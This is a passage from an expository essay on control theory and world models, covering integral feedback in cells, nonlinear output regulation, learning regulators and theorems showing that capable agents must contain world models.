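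This is a much weaker sense of error feedback than feeding back a thermometer reading, and it does not guarantee robustness. If the output starts to break down twice as fast, the feedforward loop settles at 1 instead of 2. A circuit that measured its output could correct for this. We can therefore learn more about a physical error signal from Wonham's version, which derives feedback from robustness, than from Sontag's.

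*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that nearly perfect adaptation may be all they need. The exact theorems therefore suggest what to look for in a real bacterium but don't prove that it is there.

### A setpoint made of two rates

Biological engineers can build an integrator with a setpoint, and the result shows where a cell can keep that setpoint. *Integral feedback in synthetic biology* (2021) explains a difficulty they face that electrical engineers don't. An error can be positive or negative, but a cell can't contain a negative number of molecules, so no single molecule's abundance can represent the error directly.

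Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, solved this with two molecules, Z₁ and Z₂, that destroy each other. To regulate the amount of a substance X, they use four reactions:

- *Reference:* the cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ.
- *Measurement:* the cell makes Z₂ at a rate θ*X*, in proportion to the amount of X.
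- *Comparison:* one Z₁ and one Z₂ meet and annihilate, at a rate η*Z*₁*Z*₂.
- *Actuation:* Z₁ promotes the production of X, either directly or through other substances.

Ignoring random fluctuations, the two controller molecules obey

*Z*₁′ = μ − η*Z*₁*Z*₂ and *Z*₂′ = θ*X* − η*Z*₁*Z*₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the annihilation term and leaves

(*Z*₁ − *Z*₂)′ = μ − θ*X*.

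The difference between the two amounts is therefore the integrator. If the system settles, the right-hand side is zero and *X* = μ/θ. For example, if the cell makes 10 molecules of Z₁ a minute, and half a molecule of Z₂ a minute for each molecule of X, then *X* settles at 10/0.5 = 20 molecules. Raising μ from 10 to 12.5 moves *X* to 25.

This calculation doesn't depend on the rest of the cell. Suppose each *Z*₁ leads to one new *X* a minute and the cell breaks down *X* at a rate of 3 per minute per molecule. Holding *X* at 20 then takes 60 molecules of *Z*₁. If *X* starts to break down twice as fast, *Z*₁ rises to 120 and *X* returns to 20. In a real cell the number of *X* molecules keeps fluctuating, but the average goes to exactly μ/θ. Briat and colleagues proved this for a large class of networks, including some with very few molecules. They also found that the noise can stabilize a network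 that would be unstable without it. Bin and colleagues report that other researchers have since built the controller in living *E. coli* and in cell-free extracts.

The amount of Z₁ alone is ambiguous, since 60 molecules would also fit a setpoint of 30 and a breakdown rate of 2. But the amounts of Z₁ and Z₂ together contain more information than a single integrator does. Once the system settles, Z₁ and Z₂ annihilate as fast as the cell makes Z₁, so ηZ₁Z₂ = μ. Someone who knew η and θ could work out the setpoint from the two amounts, with no information about the rest of the cell. The goal is therefore decodable across runs that differ only in μ. This decoding fails if θ also varies without the observer's knowledge, because a change in θ moves the setpoint but leaves ηZ₁Z₂ unchanged.

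Briat and colleagues write that the reference reaction only partly sets the reference. Doubling θ, the strength of the measurement, halves the setpoint, so the same change can be described as a sensor that reads twice as high or a goal that is half as large. The thermostat with a thermometer that reads 5% high is ambiguous in the same way, since a correct thermometer with a lower setpoint would give the same room temperature. Whether such a system has a false belief or a different goal depends on what we think its parts are for.

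Gupta and Khammash (2022), in *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks*, treat the general case. In *maximal* robust perfect adaptation, the output returns to its level despite changes in nearly all of the network's rate constants. The exceptions are the rates of the reactions that encode the setpoint, which in the antithetic circuit are μ and θ. Some exceptions are necessary, because if no rate could shift the level, nothing in the network would set it at 20 rather than 25. The units suggest why the setpoint takes two reactions here. The rate μ is in molecules per minute and θ is per minute, and only their ratio is a number of molecules.

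Other structural results concern only the wiring. Araujo and Liotta (2018) proved in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* that every network with robust perfect adaptation breaks down into modules of just two classes. Knowing that a network has this form narrows the search for its integrator, but a network with a setpoint of 20 can have the same wiring as one with a setpoint of 25.

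The table applies the five senses of representing a goal to these regulators. For the room, it treats the dial as outside the controller, as the theorem does.

| | Room's integral controller | Chemotaxis | Feedforward loop | Antithetic circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed goal | Room at the setpoint | Baseline activity, or reaching food | A steady output | A steady average of X |
| Recoverable goal | Only "zero error" | The baseline, but not what it is for | The output level | The average level |
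| Decodable goal | No | From enzyme strengths, not from methyl groups | From the rate constants | From μ/θ, or from both amounts if only μ varies |
| Operative goal variable | No | The enzyme ratio, arguably | The rate constants, arguably | μ and θ |
| Explicit objective | No | No | No | No |

If we count the dial as part of the room's controller, the controller's goal becomes both decodable and operative, even though the equations stay the same. The biological entries depend on how strictly we interpret "internal quantity". A rate constant fixed by a molecule's shape is much like the gear ratio in Watt's governor. The amount of CheR is a better candidate for an internal quantity, because a cell can make more or less of it and so shift its own baseline.

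## Nonlinear systems and regulators that adapt

An integrator can hold a cell at its baseline, even though cells are nonlinear systems, because the signals it has to cancel are constant. Signals that keep varying are harder to cancel, because a copy of the exosystem may then be the wrong model.

### The signal the controller must generate

In 1990 Alberto Isidori and Christopher Byrnes extended the regulator problem to nonlinear systems. The plant obeys *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), the exosystem obeys *w*′ = *s*(*w*), and the regulation error is *e* = *h*(*x*, *u*, *w*), where *f*, *s* and *h* are smooth functions that need not be linear. Isidori and Byrnes worked out what must be happening while the error stays at zero. For each exosystem state *w* there has to be a plant state π(*w*) and a control signal *c*(*w*) that satisfy the *regulator equations*:

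- (∂π/∂*w*) *s*(*w*) = *f*(π(*w*), *c*(*w*), *w*)
- *h*(π(*w*), *c*(*w*), *w*) = 0

The bottom equation means the error is zero. In the top one, the left side is the rate at which π(*w*) moves as the exosystem changes, and the right side is the rate at which the plant moves under the control signal *c*(*w*). If the two rates are equal, a plant that starts at π(*w*) stays at π(*w*) as *w* changes.

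For the heated room, π(*w*) is always 20 °C and *c*(*w*) is 20 − *d*, where *d* is the outdoor temperature. If the heater's output grows with the square of the control signal, *c*(*w*) is the square root of 20 − *d*.

Solving these equations isn't enough when the controller receives only an error signal, because it must then generate *c*(*w*) without measuring *w*. Natarajan and Weiss (2019), in *Minimal order controllers for output regulation of nonlinear systems*, give a precise form of Isidori and Byrnes's theorem for small signals near a resting point. A controller that receives only the error can solve the problem if and only if the regulator equations have a solution and there is an *immersion* of the exosystem, with output *c*(*w*), into an autonomous system that the designer can stabilize together with the plant.

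An immersion maps each state of one system to a state of another, so that the states still correspond as both systems evolve and the outputs are the same. It resembles the maps in Wonham's general theorem, but here the outputs that must match are control signals. The controller must be able to produce every control signal that zero error requires, and it need not reproduce anything else about the exosystem.

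Harry, Guay and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation*, write that for nonlinear systems, knowing the exosystem is neither sufficient nor necessary. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose two identical lamps warm a room and run on voltages *A* sin *t* and *A* cos *t*. Each lamp's heat is proportional to the square of its voltage. Since sin² *t* + cos² *t* = 1, the total heat is constant, and an integrator cancels it exactly even though the exosystem is an oscillator.

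A cube shows why knowing the exosystem isn't sufficient. Suppose the exosystem is an oscillator with output sin *t*, which repeats once a day, and the outdoor temperature is *d* = −10 + 5 sin³ *t*. Because

sin³ *t* = (3 sin *t* − sin 3*t*)/4,

the outdoor temperature contains a daily wave of 3.75 degrees and another wave of 1.25 degrees that repeats three times a day. The controller built earlier for a daily wave has an integrator and one oscillator. It removes the daily wave completely but leaves the room swinging by 0.3 degrees either way, three times a day. To remove this too, the controller needs another oscillator at three times the frequency. The pair of oscillators has four state variables, and the exosystem has only two.

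The number four also follows from the algebra. If the exosystem's state is (*w*₁, *w*₂), with *w*₁′ = *w*₂ and *w*₂′ = −*w*₁, there are four cubic products, *w*₁³, *w*₁²*w*₂, *w*₁*w*₂² and *w*₂³. The rate of change of each is a weighted sum of the others, so they form a linear system that can generate *w*₁³. The same method works whenever *c*(*w*) is a polynomial in the exosystem's state, because a polynomial contains finitely many products.

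*Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* (Wang, Guay and Braatz, 2026) includes a real control problem of this kind. It uses the Duffing system, a standard model of an oscillator whose spring force includes the cube of the displacement. If the oscillator's position has to follow a wave of frequency σ, the cubic term adds a wave of frequency 3σ to the signal the controller must reproduce. That signal obeys a fourth-order equation, although the exosystem is second-order.

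Keeping one oscillator and cubing its output would fail the theorem's stability condition. A cube is almost flat near zero, so small corrections to the oscillator would hardly affect the control signal, and the loop couldn't bring the oscillator into step. Natarajan and Weiss likewise construct an example that has no solution unless the immersion is larger than the exosystem, though in many applications a copy of the exosystem is enough.

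The shortcut does work for the squared heater. If the controller sends the square root of what the earlier linear controller would have sent, the squaring undoes the root and the loop behaves as if the heater were linear. The controller still regulates exactly if the heater is 10% too strong. But if the heater's output really grows with the power 1.9 of the control signal instead of 2, exact regulation requires extra waves that the controller has no oscillators to produce. An error of about three thousandths of a degree then remains.

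### An impossibility theorem

The slightly misjudged heater illustrates a general limit. In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021) asked whether a more sophisticated nonlinear controller could keep the error at exactly zero despite small nonlinear changes in the plant.

The first result, based on a design by Marconi, Praly and Isidori, applies to plants with one input and one output that meet two conditions: the control signal acts directly on the error's rate of change, always in the same direction, and the rest of the plant settles down if the error stays at zero. For every such plant, there is a finite-dimensional nonlinear controller that regulates it exactly, provided the plant is the one the designer assumed.

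Robustness is another matter, even for the very simple plant

*x*′ = *w*₁ + *u*.

The goal is to hold *x* at zero, and the disturbance is *w*₁ = sin *t*. The exosystem's other state variable is *w*₂ = cos *t*. An ordinary oscillator with stabilizing feedback solves this problem, and it still does if the plant changes but remains linear. Bin and colleagues allow one more kind of change. They add a term *q*(*w*), which can be any continuous function of the exosystem's state as long as its values are small:

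*x*′ = *w*₁ + *q*(*w*) + *u*.

The exosystem doesn't change. To keep *x* at zero, the controller must now produce *u* = −sin *t* − *q*(sin *t*, cos *t*).

The proof depends on how many different signals *q* can add. For example, sin 2*t* = 2 sin *t* cos *t*, so the term *q* = 0.02*w*₁*w*₂ adds the wave 0.01 sin 2*t*. Because sin *nt* and cos *nt* are polynomials in sin *t* and cos *t*, a small *q* can add any sufficiently small combination of a constant and the first *N* harmonics (waves at 1, 2, … *N* times the exosystem's frequency). Such a combination has 2*N* + 1 independent coefficients, one for the constant and two for each harmonic.

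Once the error stays at zero, the controller's behaviour depends only on its own state, so it needs a suitable state for each combination of coefficients. If *m* numbers describe the state, the dynamics define a smooth map from an *m*-dimensional space of states onto a solid region of a (2*N* + 1)-dimensional space of coefficients. By the Morse–Sard theorem, this is impossible if *m* is less than 2*N* + 1, just as a smooth curve can't fill a square.

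In the proof, *m* counts the exosystem's two state variables as well as the controller's, so it is 12 for a ten-variable controller. Six harmonics and a constant have 13 coefficients, so that controller will fail to regulate the plant exactly for some small *q* with at most six harmonics. A larger controller could handle more harmonics, but *N* has no upper limit, however small *q* has to be. Therefore no smooth controller with finitely many state variables can regulate this plant exactly under every small continuous change.

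A designer who knew which polynomial *q* had appeared could build a controller for that altered plant, but no single controller works for all of them. In the linear theory, by contrast, one controller can work even when the changes in the plant are large, as long as they preserve linearity and stability. Those changes alter the size and timing of the waves the controller has to produce, but never add a new frequency.

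### Where exact regulation survives

The theorem doesn't apply to integral control when the outside signals are constant. Any function of a constant is constant, so a nonlinear plant can't turn such a signal into a series of waves. Bin and colleagues note that if the signals and the changes in the plant are small, a suitably stable loop still settles, and the integrator then ensures zero error, as in the linear case.

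Exact regulation also remains possible if the exosystem is linear and known and the plant's equations stay polynomials of a fixed degree. The coefficients may change, but the number of harmonics stays limited. The cubed weather belongs to this class as long as the designer knows that no power higher than a cube will occur.

For other nonlinear changes, a controller can still remove chosen harmonics from the error. Suppose it has seven state variables, which form an integrator and three oscillators at one, two and three times the daily frequency. Bin and colleagues prove that the final error then contains no constant part and no wave at any of those three frequencies. This holds under small nonlinear changes, provided the loop stays stable and settles into a pattern that repeats daily.

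The reason is resonance. If the error contained a wave at an oscillator's frequency, it would push that oscillator in time with its motion, and the swing would keep growing. So if the oscillator settles into a steady swing, the error can't contain that wave. Any remaining error is at the fourth harmonic and above.

Bin and colleagues leave open two routes to exact regulation. One is an infinite-dimensional controller, such as a repetitive controller, which stores a whole cycle of its signal. The other is a controller that switches abruptly or combines continuous motion with jumps (a hybrid controller). But they point out that building either may require approximations that make the regulation inexact. They conclude that approximate regulation is the right objective for an uncertain nonlinear plant.

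### Approximate regulation

The linear necessity theorem shows that a controller that achieves robust exact regulation must contain an internal model. A smooth, finite-dimensional controller that faces varying signals and unrestricted small nonlinear changes can't achieve such regulation, so we can't use the theorem to infer what is inside it. The same applies to an animal or a neural network trained as a controller, to the extent that smooth, finite-dimensional equations describe it. Such agents may still regulate extremely well, but inferring an internal model from their success would require a version of the principle that allows small errors.

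Bin and colleagues call regulation *approximate* if the error eventually stays below some bound ε, and *practical* if the designer can make ε as small as desired by tuning the controller. Neither property requires a model, because a proportional controller with very high gain can achieve both in the idealized room. An approximate version of the internal model principle must therefore account for how strongly the controller responds to errors.

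The room shows how such a trade-off works. Suppose the controller sends its own estimate *û* of the required signal *c*, plus a correction of *k* units for each degree of error. The error then obeys

*e*′ = −(1 + *k*)*e* + (*û* − *c*),

and eventually it is no larger than the biggest mismatch between *û* and *c*, divided by 1 + *k*. Let the outdoor temperature swing by 5 degrees either way. A controller that ignores the wave and sends a constant *û* = 30 needs a gain of 49 to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of a degree. A controller that predicts the wave to within 10% needs a gain of only 4.

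We can also rearrange the equation as *û* − *c* = *e*′ + (1 + *k*)*e*. If the error and its rate of change are small and the gain is moderate, *û* must be close to *c*. A good regulator with a limited gain must therefore have nearly the right signal. But it could get that signal from an outdoor thermometer, or replay yesterday's heating from a recording. The equation constrains the signal but not how the regulator produces it, so it shows much less than the linear theorem does.

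Sepulchre and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider theory that a small error requires small uncertainty, and that a controller can reduce the effect of uncertainty only through a higher feedback gain or more calibration parameters (adjustable numbers that have to match the outside world). This rule helps designers, but it doesn't identify a component that every successful regulator must contain.

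### Regulators that learn the signal

If the designer doesn't know *c*(*w*), the controller may be able to learn it while running. The oldest approach is the *adaptive internal model*, which estimates a wave's frequency as well as its size and timing. In the room with a slightly mistuned oscillator, an adaptive model would adjust its frequency from 1 towards the correct 1.1, and the leftover swing would die away.

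Lu, Guay and colleagues (2025) report in *Nonadaptive Output Regulation of Second-Order Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* that such designs can cancel a sum of finitely many waves with unknown frequencies, sizes and timings. The estimates converge to the true values if the model is no larger than necessary. The designer still has to specify how many waves to expect and how the unknown numbers enter the equations. Sepulchre and colleagues describe adaptation as adding the equation θ′ = 0 to the internal model, where θ is the unknown parameter. The controller then treats the frequency as another unknown constant, much as an integrator does with the right heating power.

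Adaptation can also make a controller fragile. Engineers usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the desired behaviour. A strict Lyapunov function shrinks whenever the system is away from the desired state. Adaptive designs usually have only a weaker kind, which never grows but can stop shrinking while the estimates are still wrong. For example, if the weather is constant for a month, the controller cannot learn the frequency of a daily wave from the error, and small unmodelled influences can make its estimate drift. Lu and colleagues designed their method to avoid *bursting*, in which an adaptive system that seemed settled suddenly produces large errors. Wang and colleagues cite counterexamples in which even small outside inputs make an adaptive system's variables grow without bound.

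#### Learning a map from data

*Identification-based* regulators fit a function to data. Harry and colleagues describe earlier designs that use least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimize the squared prediction errors. The designer has to choose a family of functions with a finite number of parameters, and the final regulation error depends on how well the fitted function predicts.

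Harry and colleagues replace this family with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that represents a probability distribution over functions and updates it as data arrive. Their controller contains a stable filter

η′ = *M*η + *Nu*,

where the control signal *u* is the input and *M* and *N* are matrices that the designer chooses. The filter's state η summarizes recent control signals. If the filter is large enough, its state under perfect regulation determines the control signal required at that moment. The required size is 2(*n*_w + *n*_z + 1), where *n*_w is the number of exosystem variables and *n*_z is the number of plant variables other than the output. For the room with a constant plus a daily wave, *n*_w is 3 and *n*_z is 0, so the filter has eight variables.

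The controller has to learn the map from η to the required signal. It starts with error feedback alone and records pairs of filter states and control signals. At regular intervals it fits the Gaussian process to the most recent pairs, then adds the prediction to the error feedback. The ideal signals are unknown, but strong feedback keeps the error small, so the signals the controller actually sends are close enough to learn from.

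Harry and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error enters a small range around zero, but not that it reaches zero. The size of this range depends on how accurate the learned map is. The designer supplies the filter, the feedback gain and a *kernel*, which specifies how similar the map's values should be at neighbouring filter states. The proof also assumes that the regulator equations have a solution and that the map is smooth in the sense the kernel requires.

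#### Learning without an adaptation rule

Lu et al. and Wang et al. use a similar filter but calculate the unknown frequencies directly from the filter's state, without a separate rule for updating estimates. For a single wave, the filter has four variables. Once the filter has settled, these variables are a filtered copy of the wave, η₁, and its first three derivatives, η₂, η₃ and η₄. A wave with frequency σ satisfies η₃ = −σ²η₁. If η₁ is 2 and η₃ is −0.5, then σ² is 0.25 and the frequency is 0.5.

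When η₁ is zero, this equation can't determine the frequency, so the full method solves two equations together:

- η₁*a*₁ + η₂*a*₂ + η₃ = 0
- η₂*a*₁ + η₃*a*₂ + η₄ = 0

For a pure wave, the solution is *a*₁ = σ² and *a*₂ = 0. More waves require more equations of the same kind. At isolated moments the equations may still have no unique solution, so Wang and colleagues use a smooth approximation near those moments.

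The frequency estimate becomes correct as the filter settles, and both groups obtain a strict Lyapunov function for the whole loop. Lu and colleagues treat second-order systems, in which the controller also measures the plant's state. Wang and colleagues need to measure only the output, and they allow the control signal to reach the output through a longer chain of integrations. In their Duffing simulation, the design allows for any frequency between 0.1 and 1, and the true frequency is 0.5. The error is close to zero within 50 seconds, and the estimates converge to the true coefficients of the fourth-order equation. The feedback gain in the simulated controller still adapts, increasing as long as there is an error.

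This method achieves exact regulation without contradicting the impossibility theorem, because Wang and colleagues assume that the required signal is a polynomial in the exosystem's state. That assumption limits the number of harmonics and rules out the unrestricted changes that no finite controller can handle. They also assume that every wave the model allows for is present, since otherwise the equations for the frequencies wouldn't have a unique solution.

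| Design | What it learns | What the designer supplies besides the error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed oscillators | Sizes and timings of the waves | Frequencies, stabilizing feedback | Zero in the linear case |
| Adaptive internal model | Frequencies as well | Number of waves, form of the equations, update rule | Zero if the assumptions hold |
| Least-squares identification | Parameters of a chosen family of functions | The family, stabilizing feedback | Depends on prediction accuracy |
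| Gaussian process | A map from filter state to control signal | Filter, kernel, feedback gain | Small |
| Nonadaptive learning | Frequencies, from the filter's state | Number of waves, filter, polynomial assumption, feedback design | Zero if the assumptions hold |

None of these regulators learns what to aim for. The designer chooses the regulated variable and the reference, and the controller receives their difference as a measurement. A controller that regulates a room's temperature therefore can't learn from its data that the thermometer reads 5% high.

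In the room example, the Gaussian process would learn to predict the required heating, which combines the effects of the target temperature and the weather into one quantity, as the integrator's total does. These designs can therefore learn a detailed model of what the plant requires without learning a separate description of the target.

### Regulating events instead of trajectories

Sepulchre and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on the wrong difficulty. More elaborate internal models are available, but an exact model works only if its parameters match the outside world exactly, a requirement they call *calibration*. An integrator doesn't need calibration, and calibrating a model for a few known frequencies is manageable. But they doubt that a biological synapse that varies from hour to hour even has a single true parameter value to find.

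They also reject adaptation as a general remedy, arguing that it has historically reduced robustness. The nonadaptive designs partly resolve this objection, since they have strict Lyapunov functions. The deeper objection remains, because these designs still depend on the assumption that the signal is generated by a fixed number of waves with definite frequencies.

Sepulchre and colleagues propose to regulate events, such as the spikes of a neuron or the moments when a pendulum passes a certain angle, and to let the motion between events vary. Fireflies, for instance, flash together while flying along different paths.

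Part of their case comes from an experiment, published in 1995, in which Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same cortical neuron 25 times. When the current was constant, the first few spikes occurred at similar times in each trial, but later ones drifted apart. When they repeated the same irregularly fluctuating current, the spikes occurred at nearly the same times in every trial. Under a constant current, nothing corrects a small shift in the neuron's timing. The fluctuating current keeps triggering the neuron afresh, so small differences die out.

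In one of their simulations, spikes in one neuron cause unwanted spikes in another. A conventional regulator would contain an exact model of the connecting synapse and inject the opposite current at every moment. An event regulator only has to supply enough inhibition to keep the second neuron below its firing threshold. With this controller running, the first neuron's four spikes cause no spikes in the second, even when the model's parameters are somewhat wrong. However, the controller receives the first neuron's voltage directly, so it is closer to a heating controller with an outdoor thermometer than to one that works from the error alone.

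The other example does use feedback about timing. Four artificial neurons produce bursts that drive two motors, which push a pendulum. The feedback loop compares the timing of the pendulum's crossings with the circuit's events and advances or delays the next burst. Two electrical parameters are enough to set the length and frequency of the bursts. Sepulchre and colleagues call the circuit an internal model because it generates the required sequence of events, even though its voltages don't resemble the pendulum's motion.

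Halfway through this simulation, they change the connections between the neurons from inhibitory to excitatory. The motors then push at the same time instead of alternately, and the pendulum goes from small swings to large ones. The connection strengths are therefore operative goal variables. But the designers put them there for this purpose, and no theorem shows that an event regulator must have anything like them. Sepulchre and colleagues write that a theory of event regulation doesn't exist yet, so there is no result about what kind of internal model event regulation would require.

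## Theorems that derive a world model from success at many tasks

The internal model principle concerns perfect performance of a single task, whereas several newer theorems assume that an agent does reasonably well at many tasks. The model they derive is also closer to what people usually mean by a world model, which is knowledge of what would happen if the agent took different actions.

### A regulator that learns its task late

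Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repaired Conant and Ashby's result by giving the regulator information in two rounds. The regulator first receives data about the system and stores some of it. It then receives a second piece of information, which determines its task, and must choose an action using that information and what it stored.

Suppose a caretaker reads the weather reports each evening and leaves a note for the night porter, who decides whether to protect the building's pipes. Frozen pipes cost £100. If protection always costs £50, the porter should pay for it whenever the chance of freezing is above 50%, so the caretaker only needs to write "yes" or "no". But if the price varies and the porter learns it only after the caretaker has gone home, a 30% chance and a 40% chance need different notes. At a price of £35, the porter should protect the pipes if the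 chance is 40% but not if it is 30%. For any two different probabilities, there is a price at which the porter should protect the pipes for one but not the other, so every probability needs its own note. If the caretaker also writes no more than necessary, two sets of reports that both imply a 30% chance lead to the same note.

Wentworth proved in general that a regulator's memory corresponds one-to-one to the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first round of data. The proof assumes that the regulator acts optimally, that it stores as little as it can while doing so, and that for any two different beliefs about the system, some task has different best responses. Weaker versions show only that a regulator is equivalent to one that estimates the system's state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends one of these to noisy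 outcomes.

The result depends on the memory being minimal, since a caretaker who left the whole pile of reports would serve the porter just as well. The correspondence also holds whatever code the memory uses. The note could read "30% chance of freezing" or "protect if it costs less than £30". The second is an instruction that combines the weather with the £100 cost of damage, but it contains the same information about the weather.

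### One goal in many altered environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. The agent makes a single decision, and a utility function scores the result. The environment is a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, along with the probabilities involved. Richens and Everitt alter it through *local interventions*, such as fixing a variable at some value or adding a constant to it. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the altered environment. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

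"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, an agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links.

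The porter's decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose protection costs £35 and we don't know the normal chance *p* of freezing. We tell the porter that a refrigeration fault will freeze the pipes tonight with probability *q*, and that otherwise the night will be normal. The chance of freezing is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and protection becomes worthwhile when this exceeds 0.35. If the porter starts to protect the pipes at *q* = 0.1875, then *p* must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt use switching points like this one in their proof to recover the causal diagram as well as the probabilities. The calculation works only because we know the costs of £35 and £100, and their theorem likewise assumes that we know the utility function.

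The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already been treated. If the treatment removes a symptom without curing the disease, a doctor who knows only that the symptom and the disease usually occur together will misjudge the patients.

Richens and Everitt also proved that, conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any utility function over the same variables. The recovered model would therefore be just as useful to an agent with the opposite goal.

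The theorem requires an agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. It also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment, as when a thermostat warms a room. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did the reverse, keeping the environment fixed and varying the goal. Their theorem uses four definitions:

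- *Environment:* There are finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*ₛₛ′(*a*). The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- *Composite goal:* A sub-goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal arranges sub-goals in sequences and may allow several alternative sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.
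- *Agent:* The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that can use the whole history so far and never acts at random.
- *Failure rate:* An agent has failure rate δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

For example, a goal of depth three might require a robot to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger, or to do the same with the two rooms in the other order.

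A world model here is an estimate *P̂* of the transition probabilities. The theorem is that, for *n* greater than 1, the agent's policy fully determines an estimate with

|*P̂*ₛₛ′(*a*) − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)| ≤ √[ 2*P*ₛₛ′(*a*)(1 − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The estimate therefore becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training.

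### Where the agent switches

The proof extracts each probability by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7 at each push. We ask it to achieve either of two things:

- turn left first, and then have the door open *at most k* times in ten pushes
- turn right first, and then have the door open *more than k* times in ten pushes

After each push the robot has to return to the door and try again. It can't change the door's odds, so the only choice that matters is the first turn.

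| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at *k* = 7, so we estimate the door's probability as 7/10. A door that opened 73% of the time would lead to the same estimate, and we would need goals with more pushes to tell the two apart. We only need to know which way the robot turns first under each goal, so nobody has to push the door.

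Now suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.5, so it needs only half the best possible chance of success. It may turn left at *k* = 6, because 35% is more than half of 65%, and it may still turn right at *k* = 7. But it must turn right at 5 and left at 8. So it first turns left at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

The first turn is one sub-goal and each push adds two (pushing the door and getting the specified result), so ten pushes have depth 21. The theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.2 in this case. With a thousand pushes, the error is at most 0.046 even if the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

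A limited agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the best bet for ten pushes is that it won't open, and a robot that thinks the door is locked will make the same bet.

The recovered model also contains less information than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. If a lamp and a fan always come on together, a robot needs to know this to plan for various goals, but it doesn't need to know whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan unless someone cuts a wire. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to altered environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

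### Experiments and short horizons

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. For the least trained agents, the mean error was still 0.155 at depth 600. Deeper goals presumably helped them little because they had learned the wrong probabilities.

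Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked when the average failure rate was low. However, these agents were model-based, and each had learned a table of transition probabilities that it used to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model already known to be there, but doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

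A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve at the next step. Even an optimal myopic policy doesn't narrow the possible range of any transition probability. If a robot has to get through one of two doors with a single push, it only needs to know which door is more likely to open. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, so the robot's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

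Reaching a single state *eventually* doesn't require a model either. In these environments, a robot wandering at random is certain to reach the kitchen, and the theorem's measure of success ignores how long it takes. The goals that require a model are those an agent can fail by making a wrong choice.

An agent with one fixed reward function reveals much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the agent's optimal policy contains *n* log *m* bits of information about it, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. Describing the random environment in the experiment took up to 400 separate probabilities.

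### Chance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half. In the door test, a robot that chose its first turn by coin toss would always have a 50% chance of success. That is at least half the best possible chance, but the robot's choices would reveal nothing about the door.

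The guarantee is also weaker. For ten pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible error rises from 0.16 to 0.37. But Cifuentes's proof needs fewer goals. The choice between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" covers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results, whereas another version of the new proof uses goals with only two alternative sequences.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a chosen set of bets about what it will observe. Nayebi's theorems also cover agents that act at random and show when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot is facing one of two identical doors in a hotel. If it turned left earlier, there is a 90% chance that the stairs are behind the door, and if it turned right, a 10% chance. A robot that has forgotten which way it turned has to bet the same way in both cases, so it wins half the time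 on average instead of 90%. An agent with low regret on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet in every test. Varying the odds recovers the probabilities, as varying *q* did with the porter.

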